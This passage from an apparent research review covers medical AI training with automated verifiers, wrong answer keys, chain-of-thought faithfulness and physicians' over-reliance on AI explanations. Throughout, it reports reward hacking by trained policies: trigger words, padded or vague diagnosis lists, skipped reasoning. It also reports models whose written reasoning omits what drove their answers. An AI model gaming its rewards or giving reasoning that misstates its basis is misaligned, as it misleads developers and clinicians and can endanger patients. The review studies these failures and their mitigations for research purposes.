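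In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a version of the correction that needs only the false-negative rate raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, such corrections usually added a few points. The same version failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version against errors that a policy can trigger. Both would probably fail, because the false-positive rate changes as the policy learns to trigger those errors.

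Developers can also combine several judges. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers independently, all three accept only 0.1% of them. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, and in one study nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Requiring every judge to accept an answer also means rejecting more right answers. Gupta and Joshi found mixed results for more sophisticated ways of combining judges, and no one had tried any of these during reinforcement learning.

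Retraining the verifier on the tricks that fool it has worked better. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other tricks that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. The training runs used only one pairing of policy and judge, so it is unclear how well the method works elsewhere.

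A more accurate verifier may also help less than its test results suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based program but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Egashira and colleagues tried switching between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier in every tenth step mostly repaired the milder failures. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. In medicine, the nearest thing to a perfect verifier is a panel of physicians. In a run of the same size, the panel would have to mark 12,800 responses in total if it replaced the verifier in every tenth step, and 64,000 if it did so in every second step.

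None of these methods fixes a wrong answer key, because even a verifier that works correctly is comparing answers against wrong references. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked for Zhu and Kang.

### What should carry over to medicine

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model as in their small ones, but even that model is far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

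The algebra of J should hold in medicine because it depends only on how rewards become advantages. Exploitable false positives should also be a danger in medicine, since GRPO reinforces accepted responses whatever their subject. The danger may even be greater there, because free-text diagnoses and explanations often need a language model as the judge, and a policy can learn wording that sways such judges.

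The specific numbers are unlikely to transfer from mathematics to medicine. A model that can already solve a mathematics problem can recover from many wrong rewards, but one that has never learned which drug to give has less relevant knowledge to draw on. Results with 40% random error also don't show how many errors are safe when they all favor the same outdated treatment.

False negatives could do more harm in medicine than in arithmetic. Each arithmetic problem has one right answer, so a policy whose correct answer is rejected can change the format and keep the answer. In medicine, a verifier that rejects "ibuprofen" because its answer key lists "acetazolamide" may teach the policy to stop suggesting a drug that works, even though the policy's exam score would go up.

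What counts as a false positive also depends on what the developer wants. In the earlier eight responses to the mountain sickness question, two of the four right answers came with the false claim about beta receptors. An answer-only verifier grades all eight answers accurately. But if the goal is a right answer with a true explanation, the verifier accepts two of the six bad responses, which gives a false-positive rate of 33% and a J of 0.67. Random errors at that rate would only make the policy learn more slowly, but these errors aren't random, because the verifier accepts the false explanation whenever the answer is right.

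## Errors and exploits found in medical training

Medical training can go wrong even when the model exploits nothing, because the answer key may be wrong. Many medical models learn from MedQA questions. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three US physicians answered each of MedQA's 1,273 test questions and then assessed the key. They considered the key probably wrong on 2.9% of the questions and found 0.7% ambiguous. Another 3.8% lacked information, such as a figure or a lab result.

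These figures include only questions to which all three members of a committee objected. When a majority was enough, the committees discarded up to 20.9%, so the estimate depends heavily on how much agreement is required. The training questions come from the same exams and probably have similar faults.

Some exam questions have obvious faults. A practicing physician who reviewed exam samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question that referred to a missing "summary above" and a MedMCQA question about screening for trachoma, an eye infection, that offered overlapping age ranges as answers. The medical students who checked questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one whose answer key gave the glossopharyngeal nerve, instead of the trigeminal nerve, as the nerve for chewing.

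In other cases, it is hard to tell whether the answer key or the clinicians are wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 MedQA questions, most of them hard for the model, without seeing the key. When they disagreed with the key, either could have been wrong, or the disagreement could have come from differences between the clinicians' British training and American practice.

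Answer keys written by software can be much worse. *ClinicalBench* (2026) covers questions about hospital records, and a physician on the team rated only 44% of the audited reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. The software often treated "history of" a disease as meaning that the disease was over.

### Training on a wrong key

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured how such errors affect a trained model. They examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. To produce the answer key, GPT-4 had extracted values from the notes and scripts had done the arithmetic. One script counted part of a coma score twice. One question required a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

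Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score without seeing the answer key, and generally kept a new label if at least four agreed. By this measure, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers matched the new labels in 74% of these cases and the original labels in 20%.

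The team then used GRPO to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 4,593 questions, one with each set of labels.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases, physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test cases, new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies of the model started at 28% on the disputed cases, so training on even the faulty answer key improved the score. The 13.5-point gap overstates the typical damage from the faulty key, because the team chose cases where the two keys disagreed most. The second test favors the model trained on the new labels, because the same procedure produced those labels and the test's answers. On MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, that model was ahead by only about one point.

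Part of the gap may come from the second copy learning when not to answer. About 6% of the new training labels were "not available", so only that copy could earn a reward for declining to calculate a score. Declining is useful in medicine, but it is different from calculating more accurately.

The new key also has errors. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a vote among five copies of one model can't catch an error when all five misread the same rule. They checked the new labels against physicians' judgments but didn't test whether a policy could exploit the remaining errors.

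### Answers that match too little or too much

Even a correct answer key may list only one of several good answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on medical exams with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they removed the options. The drop reflects both the greater difficulty of recalling an answer and the risk that a judge rejects a sensible diagnosis because it is missing from the key.

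Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for suspicious answer keys among the questions that all twelve of their main models missed. They flagged a question if at least eight models chose the same answer. Such agreement may mean that the key is wrong, but it may equally mean that the models share a misconception.

A verifier can also accept a diagnosis that is too vague. If it accepts synonyms, it may accept "tumor", which describes many diseases. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) encountered this exploit and two others while training a model to diagnose tissue samples (*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*).

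Their model first reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under a microscope. It lists up to ten possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, and requests further tests. A simulator supplies the results, and the model names a final diagnosis. Hua and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 959 Chinese cases, with a larger Qwen model as the verifier. The reward for a correctly formatted response is

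reward = diagnosis score + test bonus − 0.3 (if the verifier detects an exploit)

The test bonus is 0.1 if the requested tests could distinguish between the listed diseases. The diagnosis score depends on the position i of the right diagnosis in a list of n:

diagnosis score = e^(−i ÷ τ) ÷ (e^(−1 ÷ τ) + … + e^(−n ÷ τ))

It is 0 if the right diagnosis is missing. The constant τ is 0.8 for cases with only the initial information and 1.5 for cases that include test results.

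| Position of the right diagnosis | Score, τ = 0.8 | Score, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one listed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of five | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Second of five | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Fifth of five | 0.005 | 0.035 |

With τ at 0.8, extending the list from five diagnoses to ten lowers the reward for a correct first guess by only about 0.001. Extra guesses add very little reward, but GRPO can magnify small differences. Suppose three of four responses miss the disease, the fourth lists it in fifth place for a reward of 0.005, and all four get the same test bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the fourth response an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had listed the disease first.

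The policy added rare diseases to its answer in every case, which earned it reward in the few cases where one of them was right. It also gave diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex and used labels so broad that the verifier matched them to many diseases.

Hua and colleagues responded with the 0.3 penalty and two new instructions for the verifier. It now checks for diagnoses that clearly contradict the right one, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, and for diseases that don't exist. It also compares each diagnosis with the diseases that the original pathologists considered and rejected. If the right diagnosis is Kaposi sarcoma and the pathologists also considered angiosarcoma and hemangioma, "vascular tumor" is too vague to count because it fits all three. A response that fails either check loses its diagnosis score and another 0.3.

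Both checks have gaps. Only 384 of the 959 cases came with a list of alternative diagnoses, so in the other 60% the verifier had nothing to compare a vague label with. The verifier's prompt also leaves out the patient's case, so when the policy lists prostate cancer for a woman with Kaposi sarcoma, nothing in the prompt shows that the patient is a woman.

Hua and colleagues don't report how often the policy used the three exploits before or after the repair, and they didn't train a version without the penalty. Their closest comparison varies only the diagnosis score.

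| Diagnosis score | Right diagnosis listed | Right final diagnosis | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if listed, otherwise 0 | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.7 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.3 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.4 |

Basing the reward on the right diagnosis's position in the list led to shorter lists, and the final version found slightly more of the right diagnoses while making two fewer guesses per case. A model of the same size trained by imitation listed the right diagnosis in 49.6% of cases and chose it in 30.1%. The paper gives no scores on this task for the 7-billion-parameter model before training.

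The three judge models used for testing could still be lenient, because their instructions allowed "a close approximation" of the right diagnosis and left out the check for vagueness. However, a human expert who marked 50 cases found the right diagnosis listed in 68% of them, so leniency probably didn't inflate the score much.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the repair was incomplete. A 96-year-old woman has Kaposi sarcoma on her eyelid, but the trained model's ten diagnoses don't include it. Eight of them begin with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign lump of fat.

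The model still reached the correct final diagnosis, but with considerable help from the simulator. For molecular tests, the model had asked only for "FISH, PCR, etc.", which are general laboratory methods. The simulator, which has access to the correct diagnosis, returned a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. Hua and colleagues suggest using the simulator for training. A policy trained this way could learn to request tests vaguely and rely on the simulator to select the one that reveals the diagnosis.

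### Skipped and misplaced reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, targeted two exploits in the written reasoning. A model may skip the reasoning and simply state the answer where the reasoning should be. Or it may reason outside the section marked for it. Their reward is

reward = answer score − 0.5 × leak penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

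The answer score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula doesn't define a score for a right answer in the wrong format, which is what a successful exploit produces.

To calculate the leak penalty, a program uses embeddings to measure how similar the reasoning section is to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score passes a threshold, the penalty equals that score. The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

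Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to PPO. They tested each model on 200 questions from MedQA and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Training | MedQA accuracy | MedQA exploit rate | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama | Without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
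| Llama | With penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen | None | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen | Without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen | With penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly worked for Qwen. Before training, it answered only 10% of four-option questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so much of its gain probably came from learning the answer format. Llama's drop from 11% to 6% amounts to about ten responses and could be due to chance. On the unfamiliar exam, Llama had its highest exploit rate and lowest accuracy when trained with the penalties.

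The same two detectors determine both the penalties and the exploit rate, so a response that evades them counts as free of exploits. In a separate comparison, nearly all the violations were structural. Even without the penalties, the detector for skipped reasoning flagged at most 1% of responses, so the penalty for skipping reasoning had little to correct.

Fifteen people without clinical expertise compared ten pairs of responses from Llama before and after training with the penalties. They preferred the trained model's response 74 times and the untrained model's 25 times, called both good 35 times and neither good 16 times. They judged format and clarity, not medical accuracy. They didn't see a model trained without the penalties, so their preferences can't show what the penalties added.

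Two judge models also scored the responses, and their scores barely agreed except on accuracy. One of them, Google's medical model MedGemma, rated a response as compliant even though the answer came before the reasoning. That response also diagnosed salicylate poisoning in a patient with a normal salicylate level and recommended treating it with ethanol.

Tarek and Beheshti tested their fix only against the two exploits that prompted it. A policy could avoid both penalties by writing a paragraph of filler in the right place.

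### When the model's consensus replaces the key

Hospitals have many cases without an agreed answer, which makes training without an answer key appealing. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each unlabeled test question many times, and training rewards the responses that match its most common answer. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) investigated why this works in mathematics but does poorly on medical exams.

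Suppose a model that wrongly favors digoxin answers the mountain sickness question eight times.

| Format | Answers | Responses with the reward they deserve |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 4 digoxin, 2 diltiazem, 2 acetazolamide | 2 of 8 |
| No options | 2 digoxin, 5 different wrong answers, 1 acetazolamide | 5 of 8 |

Digoxin, a wrong answer, becomes the answer key in both formats. With four options, GRPO gives the digoxin responses an advantage of +1 and the acetazolamide responses −1, so digoxin will probably win by a larger margin next time. Without options, the other wrong answers are spread across many different responses and correctly receive no reward. This protection is only partial because training still reinforces digoxin.

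To test this explanation, Fan and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics problems with and without four answer options, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy rose steadily without options, but with them it rose at first and then collapsed. The rewards were more accurate than the answers by 0.246 without options and by 0.001 with them. The format can therefore cause the failure outside medicine too.

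Training on the consensus raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four medical tests from 63.5% to 67.1%, so "collapse", the paper's word for the medical result, is too strong. But on MedQA, the model's majority answer was right no more often than before, and its responses became more alike.

Their fix, PROSE, does not use the consensus. Its reward is the lowest score Med-PRM gives to any step, or 0 if the response has no readable answer. PROSE raised the average to 74.0%.

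When Fan and colleagues used the average mark as the reward instead of the lowest, the reward climbed almost to 1 while accuracy on MedQA fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. As with a claim-based reward, adding easy steps can raise the average without improving the bad ones. For example, steps marked 0.95, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 average 0.59. Adding ten easy steps marked 0.95 raises the average to 0.85 but leaves the lowest mark at 0.2.

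A policy can raise the lowest mark by deleting the weakest step, although Fan and colleagues argue that the mark can rise only if that step improves. In Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a policy did this by writing a single empty sentence. PROSE's rule about readable answers would block that exact response, but not an empty sentence followed by an answer. The rise in accuracy suggests that the policy didn't simply stop reasoning. However, the comparison tested whether the repair prevented padding and didn't include a search for new exploits.

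PROSE also relies indirectly on answer keys. Gemini had the correct answers when it labeled Med-PRM's training data, so information from exam keys reaches the policy through the verifier. This and the familiar exam format may explain why Med-PRM works better as a reward here than it did for image questions.

Fan and colleagues say PROSE is limited because it needs a medical step verifier and a policy capable enough to improve. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PROSE averaged 73.4%, while using Med-PRM only to pick the best of 16 finished answers averaged 68.5%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, picking the best answer did better, averaging 63.3% against 61.4% for PROSE.

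The gains, all measured on final answers, carried over unevenly to other exams. After training on five-option MedQA questions, Llama improved by 9.4 points on the very similar four-option version, 6.6 points on DDXPlus (a set of diagnosis cases), and only 1.1 points on MedMCQA.

### Judges that share the model's misconceptions

A judge can also approve a false explanation because it holds the same false belief as the policy. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, describe this risk in their own method. They had a model write five chains of thought for each medical question. A judge model rated each chain for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy, and the ratings became numbers between 0 and 1:

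acceptance = coverage × accuracy × (1 − redundancy)

Chains had to score at least 0.6. The four best were ranked, and training made the higher-ranked ones more likely. Because the formula multiplies the ratings, good coverage can't make up for poor accuracy.

That protection depends on the judge detecting the error. Suppose a chain clearly explains that acetazolamide blocks beta receptors, with a coverage of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.1. A judge that detects the error might rate the chain's accuracy 0.2, for a score of 0.16, but one that makes the same error might rate it 0.9, and the chain would pass with 0.73. A true but repetitive explanation with a redundancy of 0.4 would score 0.49 and fail.

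Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge relies on confidence and doesn't check facts against outside sources, so coherent but false reasoning can pass. They add that the judge and the policy may share biases, so training could reinforce errors that both are confident about. They propose adding searches, fixed medical rules and review by clinicians, but haven't tested these.

The paper also doesn't measure how often false reasoning passes the filter. Adding the filter to supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.8 points on PubMedQA and 1.0 on MedQA, but those scores measure only whether the final answers are correct. One of the paper's examples of improved reasoning misstates the patient's record. The patient developed chest tightness after a vaccination, and the record mentions possible mild pericarditis on the heart tracing. The trained model wrote that the tracing was normal,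 and then correctly diagnosed myocarditis.

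## Whether the written reasoning shows how the model reached its diagnosis

A doctor with the patient's record could catch the false statement that Hsu and colleagues' model made about the heart tracing, but only because the model had written it down. The best argument for long written reasoning is that each added step gives a doctor another chance to find an error before acting on the diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) argue in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize which of a model's diagnoses to follow and which to override.

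The argument makes assumptions about both the text and its reader, and researchers can test each of them.

| What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The reasoning mentions the facts that determined the answer | Change a fact in the question and read the new reasoning |
| The answer depends on the reasoning | Change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| A wrong answer comes with a visible flaw | Have experts review the reasoning behind wrong answers |
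| The reader notices the flaw | Show doctors right and wrong advice, with and without reasoning |

Written reasoning can help a doctor even if it doesn't show how the model reached its diagnosis, just as a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it. But a proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, and medical reasoning almost never does. For example, a doctor who confirms that acetazolamide inhibits carbonic anhydrase still doesn't know whether the model took the patient's kidney disease into account.

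### Changing the facts of the case

The mountain sickness question in which Llama-3.1-8B overlooked the change from "acute" to "chronic" comes from an August 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and collected about 364,000 responses, including some to non-medical questions.

Xu and colleagues used a program to edit the questions. It reversed the severity of a condition ("mild" became "severe"), negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report"), swapped the patient's sex, or changed the patient's age to another stage of life (a 40-year-old became 5, 12, 75 or 85). They then recorded whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether its answer changed. Their main measure, the share of edits that the reasoning didn't mention and that didn't change the answer, averaged 72.9% across 11 open models.

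| Model | Mentioned, same answer | Mentioned, new answer | Not mentioned, same answer | Not mentioned, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8 billion parameters | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 5.6% |
| Average of 11 models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |

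The clinicians' review of the edited questions showed that keeping the same answer was usually not a mistake. That conclusion still holds, although the clinicians were less certain than their 98.5% figure suggests. One of them called 38% of the questions ambiguous and considered 27% of the edits medically invalid. The main evidence against the models is therefore their reasoning, which mentioned the edit only 10.5% of the time.

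Reasoning that doesn't mention an edit isn't always unfaithful, since it can leave out the patient's age if age played no part in the answer. This matters because roughly 60% of the edits changed age or sex, an estimate based on how often the program found something to edit. Llama's response to the mountain sickness question is worse than an omission because it discussed the wrong illness, but the main measure counts the two the same way.

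The last column of the table shows that after 16.6% of the edits, the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edit. These omissions are harder to excuse because the edit probably caused the new answer. Xu and colleagues removed most of the randomness by having the models always pick the most likely next word. A doctor reading the response could not tell that the patient's sex, for instance, had changed the diagnosis.

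Some of these answers may have changed only because the models are sensitive to any rewording. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "The patient drinks three cups of coffee daily", changed Llama's answer 26% of the time, while reversing the severity changed it 13% of the time. The two rates come from different sets of questions, because fewer questions contained a severity word. But the irrelevant sentence also changed answers more often than reversing the severity did for the other eight models in that comparison.

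Xu and colleagues saved only the answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they couldn't calculate the main measure for them. None of the open models has more than 14 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better or worse.

### A better check reverses the comparison

The program counted an edit as mentioned if the new word appeared in the reasoning, so it could miss a paraphrase, such as "a longer disease course" for "chronic". It also counted any negation as a mention of a negated finding, even if the negation applied to something else. When one of the researchers labeled 150 responses by hand and set aside 28 unclear ones, only about half of the mentions the program had counted were real.

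Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judge whether the reasoning used the edit. Its agreement with the hand labels was 0.75 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.41 for the program. The average rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 74.3%, but the results for some individual models changed a lot.

| Model | Main measure, word search | Main measure, judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 77.7% |
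| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 79.5% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.9% | 48.4% |

When the answer stays the same, HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning overlooks more edits than that of Llama, its starting model, according to the word search, but fewer according to the judge, which is probably more accurate. The audit therefore gives no good reason to think that training made HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning more or less faithful.

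Even a clear difference wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. HuatuoGPT-o1 learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning before reinforcement learning. Either stage could have changed how it responds to edits, and Xu and colleagues didn't test the version in between. The DeepSeek model, also descended from Llama, learned by imitating a different model's long reasoning and scored far lower on the measure than either of the other two models. HuatuoGPT-o1 had also trained on training questions from two of the four benchmarks, so it may have recognized familiar questions and missed the edits. Separating the effects of the two stages requires testing one model before and after reinforcement learning, as Chen, Zhang and Cai did when they swapped MedAgent-R1's search results.

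### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning without changing the question. In one test, they kept only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the reasoning steps and let the model continue. HuatuoGPT-o1 returned to its original answer from at least one of the three shortened versions on 93% of questions, compared with 87% for Llama. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models settle on an answer early and then write reasoning to go with it.

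That conclusion is too strong. A question counted even if the model gave its original answer only when it was shown three quarters of the steps. The model could also write the missing steps again before answering. A stricter test would cut the reasoning and require an immediate answer.

In other tests, the researchers deleted a step of the reasoning, swapped two neighboring steps, changed a number or inserted an irrelevant sentence. Averaged over these edits and the version cut in half, the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 1.2 points higher with the altered reasoning.

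However, these edits were mild. None replaced a true medical statement with a false one, so the audit doesn't show what HuatuoGPT-o1 would answer if its reasoning clearly pointed to the wrong drug. The rule for changing numbers applies to any number in the text, so it could turn "Step 2" into "Step 3" without changing any medical content.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. The table shows how often the answer changed.

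| Model | Irrelevant sentence inserted | One step deleted | Reasoning cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Med42-8B | 5% | 12% | 23% |

For Llama, deleting a step changed the answer no more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so its individual steps seem to have little effect on its answers. For the other four models, deleting a step changed the answer at least twice as often as adding a sentence did, so some of their answers evidently depend on the reasoning. Xu and colleagues don't list these rates for HuatuoGPT-o1.

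Xu and colleagues' last test compared answers with and without written reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points across nine open models, which they see as evidence that the models don't need it. But it lowered Llama's accuracy by 12.1 points. Unless the scoring program misread the longer responses, writing the reasoning must have changed many of Llama's answers. The test also measured only exam accuracy, and other tests have found that written reasoning reduces hallucination.

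Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the final answer, though they acknowledge that it could still help a reader check the answer. Their results better fit a weaker description, that in small models the reasoning influences some answers but is an unreliable guide to which facts about the patient mattered. When the researchers told two of the models that the final answer had to follow from the written steps, the models responded to edits much as before.

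### Whether radiologists catch the errors

A doctor might still catch errors in unfaithful reasoning, and several groups have tested whether doctors do. As far as their reports show, these groups did not use models trained with medical verifiers, so their experiments are better evidence of how well doctors catch errors than of how such training affects models.

The most favorable result comes from Spitzer and colleagues' randomized experiment. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without a language model. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model and 7.2 points more accurate than those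 who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second difference is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. If so, the radiologists should have rejected more of its wrong diagnoses. The table shows how often their own diagnosis matched GPT-4's. A range means the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

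| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists matched a right diagnosis | Radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Every wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning also had a faulty explanation, so the radiologists had errors to find. They still repeated the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% when a short response had both a wrong diagnosis and a faulty explanation. The step-by-step reasoning did much better than the ranked list, but no better than the short responses when the diagnosis was wrong.

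The benefit seems to have come from GPT-4's correct diagnoses, which radiologists matched more often when they saw its reasoning. GPT-4 also got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format, instead of 15. The reasoning format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction also removes cases where the model's help could have made the most difference.

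When the model's diagnosis was right, the radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was faulty. A false explanation of a right answer, such as the one about beta receptors, would probably not have led them to reject the answer. The false explanation does no harm if the patient needs only the diagnosis, but the doctor may remember it and apply it to another patient.

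### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

Showing sources can also increase trust in wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions. For each question, they then saw a search assistant's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

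In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions could have made both the citations and the wrong answers look more convincing. Most of the questions came from MedQA and MedMCQA, whose answer keys contain errors, so in a few of the 15 cases where a physician deferred to a citation, the citation may have been right and the key wrong.

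Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

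The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. Only half of the cases in the second group had errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group that saw the diagnoses without supporting text, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the physicians to miss errors.

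Two experiments did vary the explanation. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomized 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it over no explanation. In an earlier study of 457 clinicians, summarized in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a deliberately biased model with explanations lowered accuracy in diagnosing acute respiratory failure by 9.1 points. The explanations, which were visual, didn't help the clinicians recognize the bias.

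Doctors may also accept an explanation without noticing its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a more recent study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical text from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

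Experience seems to give doctors some protection against convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the audit, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with several kinds of explanation for an AI system's diagnosis of skin disease. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the results published in August 2026. For lay people, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the system was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, the largest gain and loss for any kind of explanation in the study. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong diagnosis came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

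Physicians also deferred more to the system when they saw its diagnosis before forming their own, especially if the language model's explanation came with it. A hospital could reduce this deference by having physicians record their own diagnosis first, whether or not the model's reasoning is faithful.

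## Tests by people who did not build the models

Most results for models trained with medical verifiers come from the teams that built them, and outsiders sometimes get very different numbers. Chen and colleagues reported that the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 answered 72.6% of MedQA questions correctly. In *G3PO*, which introduced a competing training method in November 2026, the same model scores 24.2%, about the same as random guessing. Readers can better judge which number to believe if they know what each tester had to gain and how much effort each put into the test.

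### A scale of independence

A developer who writes the test, chooses the judge and reports the score can unintentionally favor the model at every step. The 3.5% hallucination rate that Baichuan reported for M3 comes from such a test.

Developers can make their tests more credible by having clinicians compare responses without knowing which model wrote them. *Doctor-R1* (2025) paid two licensed physicians to do this. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google, 2026) had board-certified clinicians judge 97 cases. Blinding keeps the judges from knowingly favoring the developer's model, but the developer still picks the cases and the models it is compared with.

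Researchers who introduce a new model usually also report scores for older ones. They have no reason to inflate a competitor's scores, but little reason to spend time investigating why it did badly.

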